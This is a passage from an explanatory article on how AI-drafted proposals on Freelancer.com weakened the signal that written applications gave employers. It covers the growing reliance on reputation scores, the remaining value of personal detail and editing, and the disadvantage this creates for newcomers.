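Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation as tailoring lost its value. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between an applicant's reputation score and the chance of being contacted rose by 22%. This was partly sensible, because in Galdin and Silbert's data reputation still predicted five-star work in 2024, when tailoring no longer did. But before ChatGPT, visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated from proposals and prices. Reputation can therefore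 replace only a small part of the information that proposals used to provide.

Writing may also keep some value. Cui and colleagues found that the same worker was more likely to get a job after spending longer editing the AI draft. Zaki advises people who write for themselves to keep their quirks, so that readers can recognise them. Robbins and Blundell accept that imperfect human work may become more valuable for a time, as homemade biscuits did once factories made perfect ones, but they point out that AI can imitate imperfections too. Zaki has noticed that some people already add typos to chatbot text.

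A specific memory is probably harder to fake than a writing style. If a friend's thank-you note mentions the afternoon you both got lost on the way to the hospital, the friend must have remembered it, even if ChatGPT chose the words. This check works only between people who share a past.

Strangers and newcomers have fewer alternatives. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications from people who had never been hired on the site rose from one in eight before ChatGPT to one in five afterwards. These applicants have no useful reputation score and usually can't meet the employer. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift towards reputation may favour established workers over newcomers.
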